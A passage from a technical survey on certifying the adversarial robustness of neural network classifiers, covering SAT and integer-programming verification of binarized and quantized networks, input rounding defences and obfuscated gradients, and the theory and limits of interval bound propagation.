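Across both designs, the binarized networks were verified between 338 and 2,441 times as fast as the ReLU networks. This comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, because the ReLU timings come from an earlier paper and a different computer. The ReLU verifier also spent most of its time preparing the query, which took 156.7 of the 157 seconds at ε = 0.1 on MNIST. Verifying a binarized network requires no bounds on its hidden neurons, and its encoding can be reused for every image.

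The binarized networks had more certified images in two of the four settings, but in one of them only because of timeouts. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the smaller ReLU design had a certified accuracy of 80.68%, higher than either binarized network.

Accuracy on unperturbed images fell by 1 to 1.5 percentage points on MNIST and by 8 to 14 on CIFAR-10. Binarization and the penalty on large counts both contributed. Without the penalty, a binarized network of the larger design trained for ε = 8/255 classified 53.91% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, but PGD reduced that to 15.32%. The penalty made the network less accurate on unperturbed images but more robust.

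ReLU networks have since reached much higher certified accuracy. Among the certifiable CIFAR-10 classifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe, the best reach certified accuracies of 66.04% at ε = 2/255 and 35.49% at ε = 8/255, with ordinary accuracies of 83.54% and 57.19%. But α,β-CROWN often timed out on these networks.

A logical encoding also makes unusual queries easy to state. Jia and Rinard combined two MNIST networks into a system that rejects an image if they disagree, and checked whether a perturbation could make both give the same wrong answer. At ε = 0.3, this was possible for 17.21% of the images, while the better network alone could be made to give a wrong answer for 22.41%. The average query took 0.003 seconds.

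### Why the natural integer program is weak

Integer programming did worse than SAT encodings in 2018, but it can handle L1 and L2 balls with little extra effort, whereas the SAT encodings were designed for L∞. Kim and Luedtke (2025) looked for ways to make integer programming faster in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*.

The natural program gives each neuron a 0/1 output v and two big-M constraints. If c of its n literals are true and the threshold is k, these constraints amount to

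k·v ≤ c and c ≤ (k − 1) + (n − k + 1)·v.

When v is 1, the first constraint requires at least k true literals, and when v is 0, the second allows at most k − 1. The constraints are looser when the relaxation lets v be a fraction. For a neuron with 100 literals and a threshold of 50, the output should be 0 when 49 literals are true, but the constraints allow every v from 0 to 0.98. When 50 are true, the output should be 1, but the constraints allow every v from 0.02 to 1. The relaxation therefore barely restricts the output of a neuron whose count of true literals is near its threshold, and the next layer takes these loose values as input.

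Earlier methods solved a separate program for each wrong class. Kim and Luedtke's first improvement is to solve a single program, with additional 0/1 variables that let the solver select the most promising wrong class.

Their second improvement adds constraints derived one layer at a time. They first look for neurons whose output can't change. Under the L1 norm with radius ε, for instance, the weighted sum of the pixels entering a first-layer neuron can move by at most ε, so the neuron's output is fixed if the original sum is more than ε from the threshold. These neurons play the same role as stable ReLUs. Fixed outputs in one layer narrow the range of counts in the next and may fix more neurons there. If this doesn't settle the query, the method looks for pairs of neurons that can't take some combination of values, such as both being 1. Each check is a small integer program about one layer,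 with no big-M constraints.

Kim and Luedtke tested nine MNIST networks on ten images each, with a limit of one hour per query. The first column of results below gives the largest L1 radius certified for each image on their biggest network, averaged over the images. The other columns cover 445 queries on all nine networks and give times and numbers of search nodes as geometric means.

| Method | Largest radius | Queries solved | Time | Search nodes |
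|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program per wrong class | 0.64 | not compared | not compared | not compared |
| Single program | 2.17 | 376 | 212 s | 9,228 |
| With fixed neurons | 2.34 | 388 | 41 s | 78 |
| With fixed neurons and pairs | 3.88 | 431 | 26 s | 7 |

On the smallest network, all the methods certified the same radius, 7.23. An earlier technique by Han and Gómez, which computes the tightest relaxation of each neuron separately, did not help on these networks and slightly slowed the solver. As with ReLUs, the useful information was how neurons depend on one another.

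Kim and Luedtke also tried the L∞ norm on one of the medium-sized networks and certified an average radius of 0.032, about eight brightness steps. Jia and Rinard handled a radius of 0.3 in a fraction of a second, but their networks were sparse and had small counts and coarsely rounded inputs, while Kim and Luedtke's were dense and used all 256 brightness levels. MiniSatCS is also slow on such networks. It timed out after an hour on 70% of the test queries for a large MNIST network trained without the penalty on counts and without adversarial examples.

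### Traffic signs and logic gates

The traffic-sign networks in the annual competition are a harder test because they were not designed for a solver. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan proposed these networks, which distinguish 43 kinds of sign, in 2023. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists L∞ radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 for them. According to *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023), even the smallest network has about 905,000 parameters, and none is sparse, so they lack the main feature that made Jia and Rinard's networks fast to verify.

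Unlike binarized networks, logic-gate networks have no weights. Each neuron is one of the 16 possible gates with two binary inputs, such as AND or XOR. During training it computes a weighted mixture of all 16, so that the gradient isn't zero, and afterwards it keeps one. The connections are random and never change. Encoding a gate takes only a few clauses. For example, v = (a and b) becomes (not v or a), (not v or b) and (v or not a or not b). Counting is necessary only at the end, because the network predicts the class with the most true outputs.

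Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, used this encoding to check global robustness, which covers all pairs of similar inputs rather than the ball around one input. If the network classifies one input with more than a certain confidence, it must give every similar input the same class. The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and worked on tables of personal data, such as income and credit records. In similar checks of fairness, where only an attribute such as ethnicity could change, the solver finished within eight hours for every network except those with more than 100 gates per layer on the German Credit dataset.

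Kresse and colleagues checked for robustness guarantees that apply to no inputs, and reported finding some. On one income dataset, no input reached the confidence required for the guarantee when numerical features could change by four or five levels. They leave complex image datasets to future work, though Benamira and colleagues verified local robustness for a related kind of network in 2024.

### The worst case is still hard

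Binarized networks suit SAT solvers, but verifying them is still hard in the worst case. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, prove that deciding whether a binarized network ever outputs +1 is NP-complete. The reduction is simpler than for ReLU networks because the neurons already perform logic, and because no signal can be a fraction, so the proof doesn't need to test whether signals are binary. With +1 for true and −1 for false, the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2 is negative only if all three inputs are false, so one neuron computes a clause. Another neuron combines m clauses by taking the sign of their sum minus (m − 1), which is positive only if all of them are true.

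Goyal and Dutta extend this to images in which an attacker can cover a rectangle and choose each covered pixel freely. The first layer compares each pixel with 127.5 and passes the bits to the formula. Setting each threshold half a brightness step above the pixel's original value gives the same result for L∞ balls with a radius of at least one step. The unperturbed image then represents the all-false assignment, and raising a pixel by one step makes its variable true. Unless the all-false assignment already satisfies the formula, the network is robust exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Certifying a binarized network is therefore coNP-hard, as it is for ReLU networks.

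One restricted problem does become easy. If the attacker has to paint the whole rectangle in a single colour c, the total in each first-layer neuron is a linear function of c, so the neuron switches at most once as c increases. With N first-layer neurons there are at most N switching points. Between two neighbouring points none of the first layer's outputs change, so nothing later in the network changes either, and a verifier only has to run the network on a few colours for each position of the rectangle. (Goyal and Dutta's printed list contains the switching points and one colour below the first. It can miss a neuron that changes just above its switching point, so the list also needs a colour from each gap and one above the last point.)

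By contrast, verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete even with a single input. Its later layers can keep dividing the range of that input into more pieces, whereas in a binarized network only the first layer can divide it.

### Networks with a few bits per number

Most compressed networks in practical use are quantized, with numbers stored in perhaps 4 to 8 bits instead of one. After each weighted sum, the network rounds the result and clips it to the available range, so its activation function is a staircase function. A proof about the original network may not hold for the quantized one.

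*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) proves that verifying quantized networks exactly is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes NP and coNP, and most theorists believe it is larger than either. If it is, quantized networks are harder to verify than ReLU networks with exact real numbers.

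However, the theorem depends on two generous assumptions. First, the number of bits per signal is part of the problem and is written in binary, so a short description can specify signals with exponentially many bits. The proof uses one such signal to store an entire truth table. Second, the condition on the output can combine these long signals bit by bit, which Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge is more than practical specifications need. If the number of bits is fixed at 8, a bad input is short and a computer can check it by running the network, so the query is in NP, as it is for ReLU networks.

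Henzinger and colleagues also made verification faster in practice, mainly by computing bounds for each neuron and removing the parts of the staircase that the neuron can't reach. They tested a 6-bit network with about 52,650 parameters. On MNIST with a radius of 1, their method solved all 99 queries, while the best earlier method solved 92. With a radius of 4, their method solved 54 of 97 and the earlier method solved one. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothing, their method solved 18 of 44 queries with a radius of 4, and the earlier method solved none.

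## Does rounding the input protect a classifier?

Rounding the input can be enough to prove robustness, whatever network follows. Let T replace each coordinate of the input x with 1 if it is at least a threshold t and with 0 otherwise, and let F be any classifier that receives only these bits. The full classifier is F(T(x)).

In an L∞ ball of radius ε, no coordinate moves by more than ε from the center. If a coordinate of the center is farther than ε from the threshold t, it stays on the same side of t throughout the ball, so its bit can't change. If every coordinate is that far from t, T maps the whole ball to a single binary input, and F gives the same answer everywhere in the ball. This holds for any F. It also holds for every other Lₚ ball of radius ε, since no coordinate can move farther in those. If a step gadget replaces T, the coordinates must also stay outside the gadget's ramp.

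If k coordinates are within ε of t, only their bits can change. T then produces at most 2ᵏ binary inputs, and running F on each of them shows whether the classification can change. Under L∞ the coordinates move independently, so all 2ᵏ combinations can occur, except in borderline cases where a coordinate is exactly ε from t. Under L1 the changes to all coordinates must add up to at most ε, so a group of bits can flip together only if their coordinates' distances to t add up to at most ε.

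### A nine-pixel image

This small image shows a bright vertical bar on a dark background, with two doubtful pixels:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Centre | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Bottom | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.07 |

With t = 0.5, the middle column becomes all 1s and the rest becomes 0s. Suppose F counts the 1s in the middle column, subtracts the 1s elsewhere, and answers "bar" if the result is at least 2. Here the result is 3, so F answers "bar".

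The centre pixel is 0.02 from the threshold, the top right pixel is 0.06 from it, and the others are at least 0.35 away. For ε = 0.01, no bit can change. For ε = 0.05, only the centre bit can, and the two possible images score 3 and 2, so the answer is still "bar". For ε = 0.1, there are four images to check:

| Centre bit | Top right bit | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | bar |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | bar |
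| 0 | 0 | 2 | bar |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no bar |

An attacker produces the last image by lowering the centre pixel to 0.49 and raising the top right pixel to 0.50. The classifier is therefore robust exactly when ε is below 0.06. If the two doubtful pixels were 0.95 and 0.10, it would be robust for every ε below 0.35.

Near the threshold, rounding makes a small change much larger. When a pixel drops from 0.500 to 0.499, its bit changes from 1 to 0, which is a thousand times the original change. Without rounding, a perturbation of 0.1 could change the score by up to 0.9, or 0.1 for each of the nine pixels. With rounding, the same perturbation can't change the score of the clear image, but it can lower the score of the doubtful image by 2.

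### More than two levels

The argument also works with m evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1. Adjacent levels are s = 1/(m − 1) apart, with a threshold halfway between them. A coordinate keeps its level if it is farther than ε from every threshold, so a coordinate exactly on a level can move by any amount less than s/2 without changing level. If 2ε is less than s, each coordinate can reach at most two levels, and the 2ᵏ count still applies. Otherwise, the number of inputs to check is at most the product of the number of levels each coordinate can reach.

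Extra levels preserve more of the image but bring the thresholds closer together. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a fraction of about 2ε(m − 1) would lie within ε of a threshold, where m is the number of levels. For ε = 8/255, that is about 193 values with two levels and 1,349 with eight. Each of these values could round to either side of its threshold, so even two levels allow about 2¹⁹³ rounded images, far too many to check one by one. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for data that cluster around the levels.

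Rounding works best when the original data are binary. *Quantum Parity Representations* (Kim, Knitter and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracies of 100%, 93.0% and 89.6% for classifiers trained on three tasks with 5 or 10 input bits. Rounding to the nearest bit preserves these accuracies exactly for any ε below 0.5. In the paper's attacks on models with binary inputs, accuracy stayed constant up to ε = 0.3 and dropped sharply at 0.5. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the rounding step and do not claim that the learned representation itself is robust. Rounding does not protect against an attacker who can replace a 0 with a 1.

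### Thermometer encoding and hidden gradients

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman et al., 2018) proposed rounding as a defence for image classifiers. Its encoding turns each colour value x into l bits, where the kth bit is 1 if x is greater than k/l. With ten bits, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Crossing one threshold flips only one bit, whereas going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) in ordinary binary flips four.

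Like the sign function in binarized networks, the encoding has a derivative of 0 almost everywhere, which disrupts attacks that follow the gradient. Buckman et al. designed an attack on the encoded bits and trained their networks on images altered by it. They reported that the best accuracy under the strongest known attack rose from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST and from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

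*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that the improvement on CIFAR-10 disappeared when an attack replaced the missing gradient. The attack, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), keeps the rounding when it computes the network's output but replaces it with a smooth function when it computes the gradient. The simplest such function returns its input unchanged, and straight-through estimation uses the same substitute to train binarized networks.

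The nine-pixel image shows why this works. The true gradient of its score is 0 at every pixel, so an ordinary gradient attack has no direction to follow. With the substitute, the gradient is 1 for pixels in the middle column and −1 for the others, so the attack darkens the middle column and brightens the rest. With ε = 0.1, the centre pixel falls to 0.42 and the top right pixel rises to 0.54, which is enough to change the answer.

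For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues used a ramp as the substitute for each bit. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255:

| Network | Under the original attack | Under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, trained on attacked images | 80% | 30% |

The first network's accuracy had already fallen to 1% at ε = 0.015. A network trained on attacked images without the encoding kept 47% at ε = 0.031, so adding the encoding lowered accuracy. Athalye and colleagues explain that the encoded network had trained against a weak attack and had not adapted to stronger ones.

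The original evaluation already contained a warning sign. Adversarial examples made for a different network lowered the target network's accuracy to 67%, while an attack that used full knowledge of the target left it at 80%. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so the full-knowledge attack must have been failing for some reason other than the network's robustness.

Athalye and colleagues list four other signs of hidden gradients:

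- a single-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation doesn't always succeed;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none;
- a larger ball doesn't make the attack more successful.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out that a defence that adds random noise can show none of the five signs and still depend on hidden gradients. They warn against using the list as a conclusive test.

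### Pixel discretisation

In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Chen, Wu and colleagues tested rounding on five image datasets. They added a rounding step in front of existing networks, some trained normally and some on attacked images, and attacked the rounded versions with BPDA. Each cell in the last two columns gives the accuracy before and after the attack.

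| Images and ε | Training | Levels | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | normal | 2 | 99.17% / 0% | 98.76% / 75.39% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | attacked images | 2 | 98.40% / 92.72% | 98.18% / 97.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | normal | 2 | 91.18% / 0% | 77.18% / 38.07% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | attacked images | 2 | 86.26% / 71.53% | 82.68% / 66.52% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 8 | 95.01% / 4.20% | 83.66% / 9.12% |
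| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | attacked images | 8 | 87.25% / 45.50% | 86.51% / 46.80% |
| Traffic signs, 8/255 | normal | 8 | 97.35% / 7.83% | 95.06% / 18.28% |
| Traffic signs, 8/255 | attacked images | 8 | 94.11% / 74.34% | 93.08% / 74.46% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 8 | 94.50% / 27.50% | 88.10% / 30.80% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | attacked images | 8 | 96.40% / 5.20% | 94.00% / 12.90% |

Rounding helped a lot on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. On the photographs, it did little for networks already trained on attacked images, apart from a modest gain on ImageNet. The attack on the normally trained ImageNet network took only one step, so an attack with more steps might lower its accuracy further.

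Evenly spaced levels can fit the data poorly. Chen and colleagues give the example of one-pixel images whose brightness is near 0.6 in one class and near 1 in the other. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns both classes into 1. Levels at 0.6 and 1, with a threshold at 0.8, would separate them. The researchers therefore also chose levels from the data, by repeatedly taking the most common colour and removing all similar colours from the list. With 300 colours chosen this way, the CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images was 46.9% accurate under attack, almost the same as with eight evenly spaced levels.

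A second one-pixel example shows why better levels may not be enough. Ten strips of width 0.1 cover the range from 0 to 1 and alternate between class A and class B. Rounding to ten levels at the centres of the strips lets a classifier label every image correctly, but the thresholds are only 0.1 apart, so every image between 0.05 and 0.95 is within 0.05 of a threshold. With fewer levels the thresholds can be farther apart, but some images from different classes then round to the same level, so no classifier can tell them apart.

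Rounding works if the pixels form well-separated clusters. Suppose every pixel is within 1/8 of 0 or 1, and the levels learned from the data are within 1/16 of 0 and 1. After a perturbation of less than 5/16, each pixel is still less than 1/8 + 1/16 + 5/16 = ½ from its own level and more than ½ from the other. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for colour images.

In *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*, Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020) choose a separate set of colours for each image. They prove that this can give stronger guarantees than a fixed set on some datasets, and report that it helped on datasets where fixed sets had failed. A proof of robustness for this method must also account for perturbations that change the chosen colours.

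### Certificates from a finite set of images

Attacks give only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Chen and colleagues also computed a lower limit by checking the finite set of rounded images. If the nearest level to a pixel is at distance d, a perturbation of ε can only move the pixel to levels less than d + 2ε away. They listed every image that these levels allow and ran the network on each one. The method is sound, but it can reject a robust case because the list may include images that no perturbation produces.

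They applied it to the 10,000 MNIST test images and gave up on an image if its list exceeded a limit of between 2²⁵ and 2³⁰ rounded images, depending on ε.

| ε | Certified | At least one wrong answer in the list | List too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.30% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

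At ε = 0.1, this simple method certified more images than the 94.18% that Chen and colleagues cite as the best earlier result. At ε = 0.3, a rounded network trained on attacked images kept 97.24% accuracy under their attack, but the method certified only 4.31% of images. Nearly all of the difference comes from images whose lists were too long to check, so the true robust accuracy could be close to either percentage. A logical solver can avoid the list, as Jia and Rinard's does for binarized networks with rounded inputs.

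In the median MNIST image, 47 of the 784 pixels could change level, which gives 2⁴⁷ possible rounded images. (The article mistakenly gives this number as 47.) For the median CIFAR-10 image with 300 colours, the number is about 300²⁷⁶, or 10⁶⁸⁴. Rounding makes the set of possible images finite, but the constructions that read formulas from thresholded inputs show that checking this set can still be coNP-hard if many pixels are near a threshold.

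Tables of personal data are easier because they have few columns. Kresse and colleagues used thermometer encoding with at most 20 levels per number for their logic-gate networks, and measured perturbations in levels. A guarantee for a change of one level covers every change to the original number smaller than the gap between neighbouring thresholds. On one income dataset, networks with 300 gates in the last layer averaged 83.4% accuracy. This accuracy is not certified, because the guarantees apply only above a certain confidence.

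### Rounding inside the network

Some recent networks round their internal signals instead of their inputs. An encoder turns the input into a list of real-valued vectors, and the network replaces each with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) points out that this replacement step also has zero gradient almost everywhere, so hidden gradients can make these networks look robust too.

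The margin argument still applies, but it requires a bound r on how far any perturbation in the ball can move a vector produced by the encoder. If the vector's second-nearest codebook entry is more than 2r farther away than its nearest, the choice of entry can't change. Finding a valid r means bounding the encoder's output, which is itself a verification problem for a continuous network.

*Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) uses such codes to defend radio signal classifiers. Each signal becomes 64 codes, each chosen from 128 entries, which gives 128⁶⁴ = 2⁴⁴⁸ combinations. Without a bound on the encoder, a verifier would have to consider all of them.

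Even a proof that no code changes may not guarantee that the prediction stays the same. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) tests whether a codebook can protect a chest X-ray classifier never trained on perturbed images. Its network adds the codes to the unrounded features before the final layer predicts 14 diseases, so a perturbation can change the prediction through those features without changing any code.

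## Can a network be built so that simple interval arithmetic proves its robustness?

Exact verifiers may need exponential time, so networks whose robustness can be proved by a much simpler method would be useful. The simplest widely used method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. It takes about twice as much computation as running the network once.

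*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rules in terms of each interval's centre and radius. If the signals entering a layer have centres c and radii r, the weighted sums have centres Wc + b and radii |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it to both ends of the interval. At the output, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes, IBP computes a lower bound on the difference between the correct class's score and each other score. If all these bounds are positive, the network is robust. IBP is sound but not complete, so a negative bound does not prove that the network is vulnerable.

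### How intervals lose information

When one input feeds two neurons and a later neuron combines their outputs, IBP treats the two signals as independent. This is why the quick bound for the small network from the beginning was so loose. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives the simpler example of x − x, which is always 0. If x lies between 0 and 1, IBP gives a range of −1 to 1 for x − x.

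How much information IBP loses depends on how the network computes a function. The step gadget (ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − μ))/μ can also take a nested form:

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x/μ)).

Both forms compute the same ramp, which reaches 1 at x = μ and stays at 1 for larger x. If μ = 0.1 and x lies between 0.3 and 0.5, the output is always 1.

| Difference form | Interval | Nested form | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
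| ReLU(x) | 0.3 to 0.5 | ReLU(x/0.1) | 3 to 5 |
| ReLU(x − 0.1) | 0.2 to 0.4 | 1 minus this | −4 to −2 |
| Their difference | −0.1 to 0.3 | ReLU of this | exactly 0 |
| Divided by 0.1 | −1 to 3 | 1 minus this | exactly 1 |

For an interval of width w to the right of the ramp, the difference form gives bounds of 1 − w/μ and 1 + w/μ, so a steeper ramp makes the bounds looser. With μ = 0.001, they would be −199 and 201 in this example. The nested form needs a second layer, but it is exact on every interval. It passes a single signal through monotonic operations, so the ends of one interval always give the ends of the next.

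The binary test gadget, b(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, has the same weakness as the difference form. For x between 0 and 1, each ReLU lies between 0 and ½, so IBP bounds b between −½ and ½, while the true range is −½ to 0. To reach ½, x would have to be 0 in one neuron and 1 in the other.

This error is enough to make IBP fail on the penalty classifiers that encode formulas. In the example with four clauses on two variables, the score never exceeds −1, but IBP's upper bound is 4, above the threshold of −½.

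### A network for every continuous function

Baader and colleagues asked whether better encodings could always avoid such losses. They proved that for every continuous function f on a closed, bounded set, and every error δ above 0, there is a ReLU network whose two IBP bounds are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box of inputs in the set. A single point is also a box, so the network's outputs are within δ of f as well.

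The function f can itself be a trained network. If f is accurate and robust, there is another network that is nearly as accurate, and IBP can prove nearly everything about that network that a complete verifier could prove about f. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training doesn't find such a network, either the network was too small or the training method was at fault.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* extends the theorem to "squashable" activation functions. An activation function is squashable if it, or a function built by combining copies of it, never decreases and levels off at different values on the left and right. The sigmoid qualifies directly, and ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there.

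The proof uses steep steps to isolate small boxes of input space. To mark the interval from 0.2 to 0.4, for example, the network subtracts a step just after 0.4 from a step just before 0.2. The result is 1 inside the interval and 0 beyond a narrow margin on each side. For a box in two dimensions, the network adds the results for the two coordinates. The sum is 2 inside the box and at most 1 beyond the margin, so another step can turn it into a function called a bump, which is 1 inside the box and 0 beyond the margin. If the steps have the nested form, IBP computes the bump exactly for any input region that lies entirely inside the box or entirely beyond its margin.

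Simply adding up bumps to copy the shape of f would not work. Suppose f is 1 everywhere and the network covers its domain with ten bumps. For an input region that touches all ten, IBP gives each bump a range of 0 to 1 and their sum a range of 0 to 10. Baader and colleagues avoid this problem as follows:

- They cut the range of f into thin horizontal slices. Each slice has its own subnetwork, which should output 1 where f is above the slice and 0 where f is below it.
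- They lay a grid over the inputs. For each slice, they add a bump for every box on the grid where f is above the slice, including large boxes made of many cells.
- They clip the sum of the bumps at 1, multiply it by the height of the slice and add up all the slices.

If f is well above a slice throughout an input region, one of the large boxes contains the whole region. That box's bump is exactly 1 and the other bumps can't be negative, so clipping gives exactly 1. If f is well below the slice, all the bumps are exactly 0. A slice between the minimum and maximum of f takes values from 0 to 1, so an interval of 0 to 1 is accurate for it. Only the few slices close to the minimum or maximum can introduce error, each by no more than its own height.

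For example, Baader and colleagues divide the function −x³ + 3x, for x from −2 to 2, into five slices of height 0.8. For x between −1 and 1, the function runs from −2 to 2, and IBP bounds the network's output between −2 and 1.2. This upper bound is 0.8 below the function's maximum, which is within the permitted error δ of 1.6. It is still valid for the network, which only approximates the function.

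### The size of these networks and the difficulty of finding them

For m inputs, one bump takes 4m + 2 ReLUs in the construction from *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* and 10m − 3 in the earlier one. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, that is a manageable 3,138 or 7,837 ReLUs, but the number of bumps is unmanageable. Even if the grid only cuts each pixel's range in half, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10³⁷⁴, because a box can use either half or the whole range for each pixel. A slice may need a bump for nearly all of them.

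No construction can be efficient for every network unless P = NP. Suppose a fast procedure could convert any network into one that computes nearly the same function and has nearly exact IBP bounds. Running IBP once on the new network would then give the approximate range of the original. But estimating the maximum of an output between 0 and 1 with an error below ½ is enough to solve 3-SAT, as shown with the penalty network. The same argument rules out fast conversion for any other fast method of computing bounds, even one more precise than IBP.

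*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* proves that estimating the range is also coNP-hard for errors below ½, because the minimum can reveal whether a formula is true for every assignment.

Its proof for 3-SAT handles fractional inputs in a new way, without binary tests. A steep function maps a literal to false if its value is 0.6 or less and to true if it is 0.7 or more. Since x and 1 − x can't both be above 0.6, "x" and "not x" can't both count as true. When every input is ½, every literal is false, and so is every clause. In the faulty 2017 proof, the same input made every clause appear true.

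This hardness result applies to converting arbitrary networks. Training may still find a network that IBP can prove robust for a particular task, and it doesn't have to start from a finished robust network.

### Three points that defeat intervals

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that IBP has limits even on a dataset of three points. The points −2 and 2 have the label −1, and 0 has the label +1. The network's output must have the same sign as the label. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so balls of any radius below 1 don't overlap. The theorem states that no ReLU network of any size or shape allows IBP to prove all three points robust for every radius below 1.

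The function 1 − |x| is robust at all three points for every such radius. A network can compute it as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). In a ball of radius r around 0, the function's true minimum is 1 − r, but IBP gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r because it bounds the two ReLUs separately, as if both could equal r at once. IBP therefore proves robustness at 0 only for radii below ½.

No other network can succeed completely. The output must be negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so by continuity it is 0 at −1. It is also 0 at 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network has the same output at two points, there is an interval strictly between them for which the IBP bounds include that output. This interval fits inside a ball around 0 with a radius below 1. IBP bounds never get tighter when the input region grows, so they include 0 for that ball too, and the proof of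 robustness fails.

The same argument applies to binary tests. A test outputs 0 at both 0 and 1, so any ReLU network that computes b has an interval strictly between 0 and 1 where IBP can't exclude an output of 0. For example, on the interval from ¼ to ¾, IBP gives an upper bound of 0 for Sälzer and Lange's gadget, while the true maximum is −¼. Rewriting the gadget can therefore reduce the error but can't remove it on every interval.

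An activation function that both falls and rises avoids this limit. If neurons could compute |x| directly, IBP would be exact for |x − ½| − ½ on every interval. However, Mirman and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that these activation functions did not make networks easier to train or verify.

### Why the theorems don't conflict

The existence theorems allow a different network for each radius, while the three-point theorem requires one network to work for every radius below 1. A family of networks shows the difference. Choose a number s from 0 up to but not including 1, and use two nested steps to build a function that

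- is −1 up to −2 + s,
- rises to 1 between −2 + s and −s,
- stays at 1 until s,
- falls back to −1 between s and 2 − s.

At radius s, all three balls lie on flat parts of the function, so IBP gives exactly −1, 1 and −1. It also succeeds for any larger radius below (1 + s)/2.

| s | Steepest slope | IBP proves robustness for radii below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 |

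Any radius below 1 is possible with a steep enough network, but each network stops short of 1.

The theorem about robust classifiers in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* requires that the original classifier's score never equal the decision threshold in any of the balls. With a finite set of balls, the score stays at least some fixed distance from the threshold, and the network's error δ can be smaller than that distance. In the three-point example, requiring robustness at every radius below 1 forces the score to approach the threshold at −1 and 1, so no δ is small enough.

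Mirman and colleagues say their theorem explains the low certified accuracy of real networks. But the usual tests fix the radius in advance, so the theorem applies to them directly only if balls from different classes touch.

Their second theorem does hold for a fixed radius, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The points are 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly −1 or 1 at each of them. For any radius 0 < α ≤ 1, IBP can't prove such a network robust at every point if there are at least 2/α + 5 points, with 2/α rounded up. When α = ½, nine points are enough.

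The output has to switch between rising and falling at almost every point, and each switch requires neurons that stay active everywhere on one side of it. Near the ends of the row, these neurons' slopes largely cancel in the actual output, but IBP adds their absolute values. A second hidden layer removes this limit for every radius below 1, because nested steps can keep the output flat in every ball, however many points there are.

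### Exact bounds in floating-point arithmetic

The existence theorems assume exact real numbers, but computers normally use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Rounding breaks parts of the original proofs, which may also require weights larger than the largest floating-point number. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) nevertheless proved a stronger theorem for floating-point networks in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*. For any function of inputs between −1 and 1, continuous or not, some floating-point network exactly computes the function's values rounded to floating-point numbers. The network's IBP bounds equal the true minimum and maximum of this rounded function on every box.

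The error can be 0 because there are only finitely many inputs. No floating-point number lies between two neighbouring ones, so a network can output 0 at one and 1 at the next without producing a fraction. The continuity obstruction therefore no longer applies. The proof uses rounding errors to merge all inputs up to a threshold into one value and all inputs above it into another.

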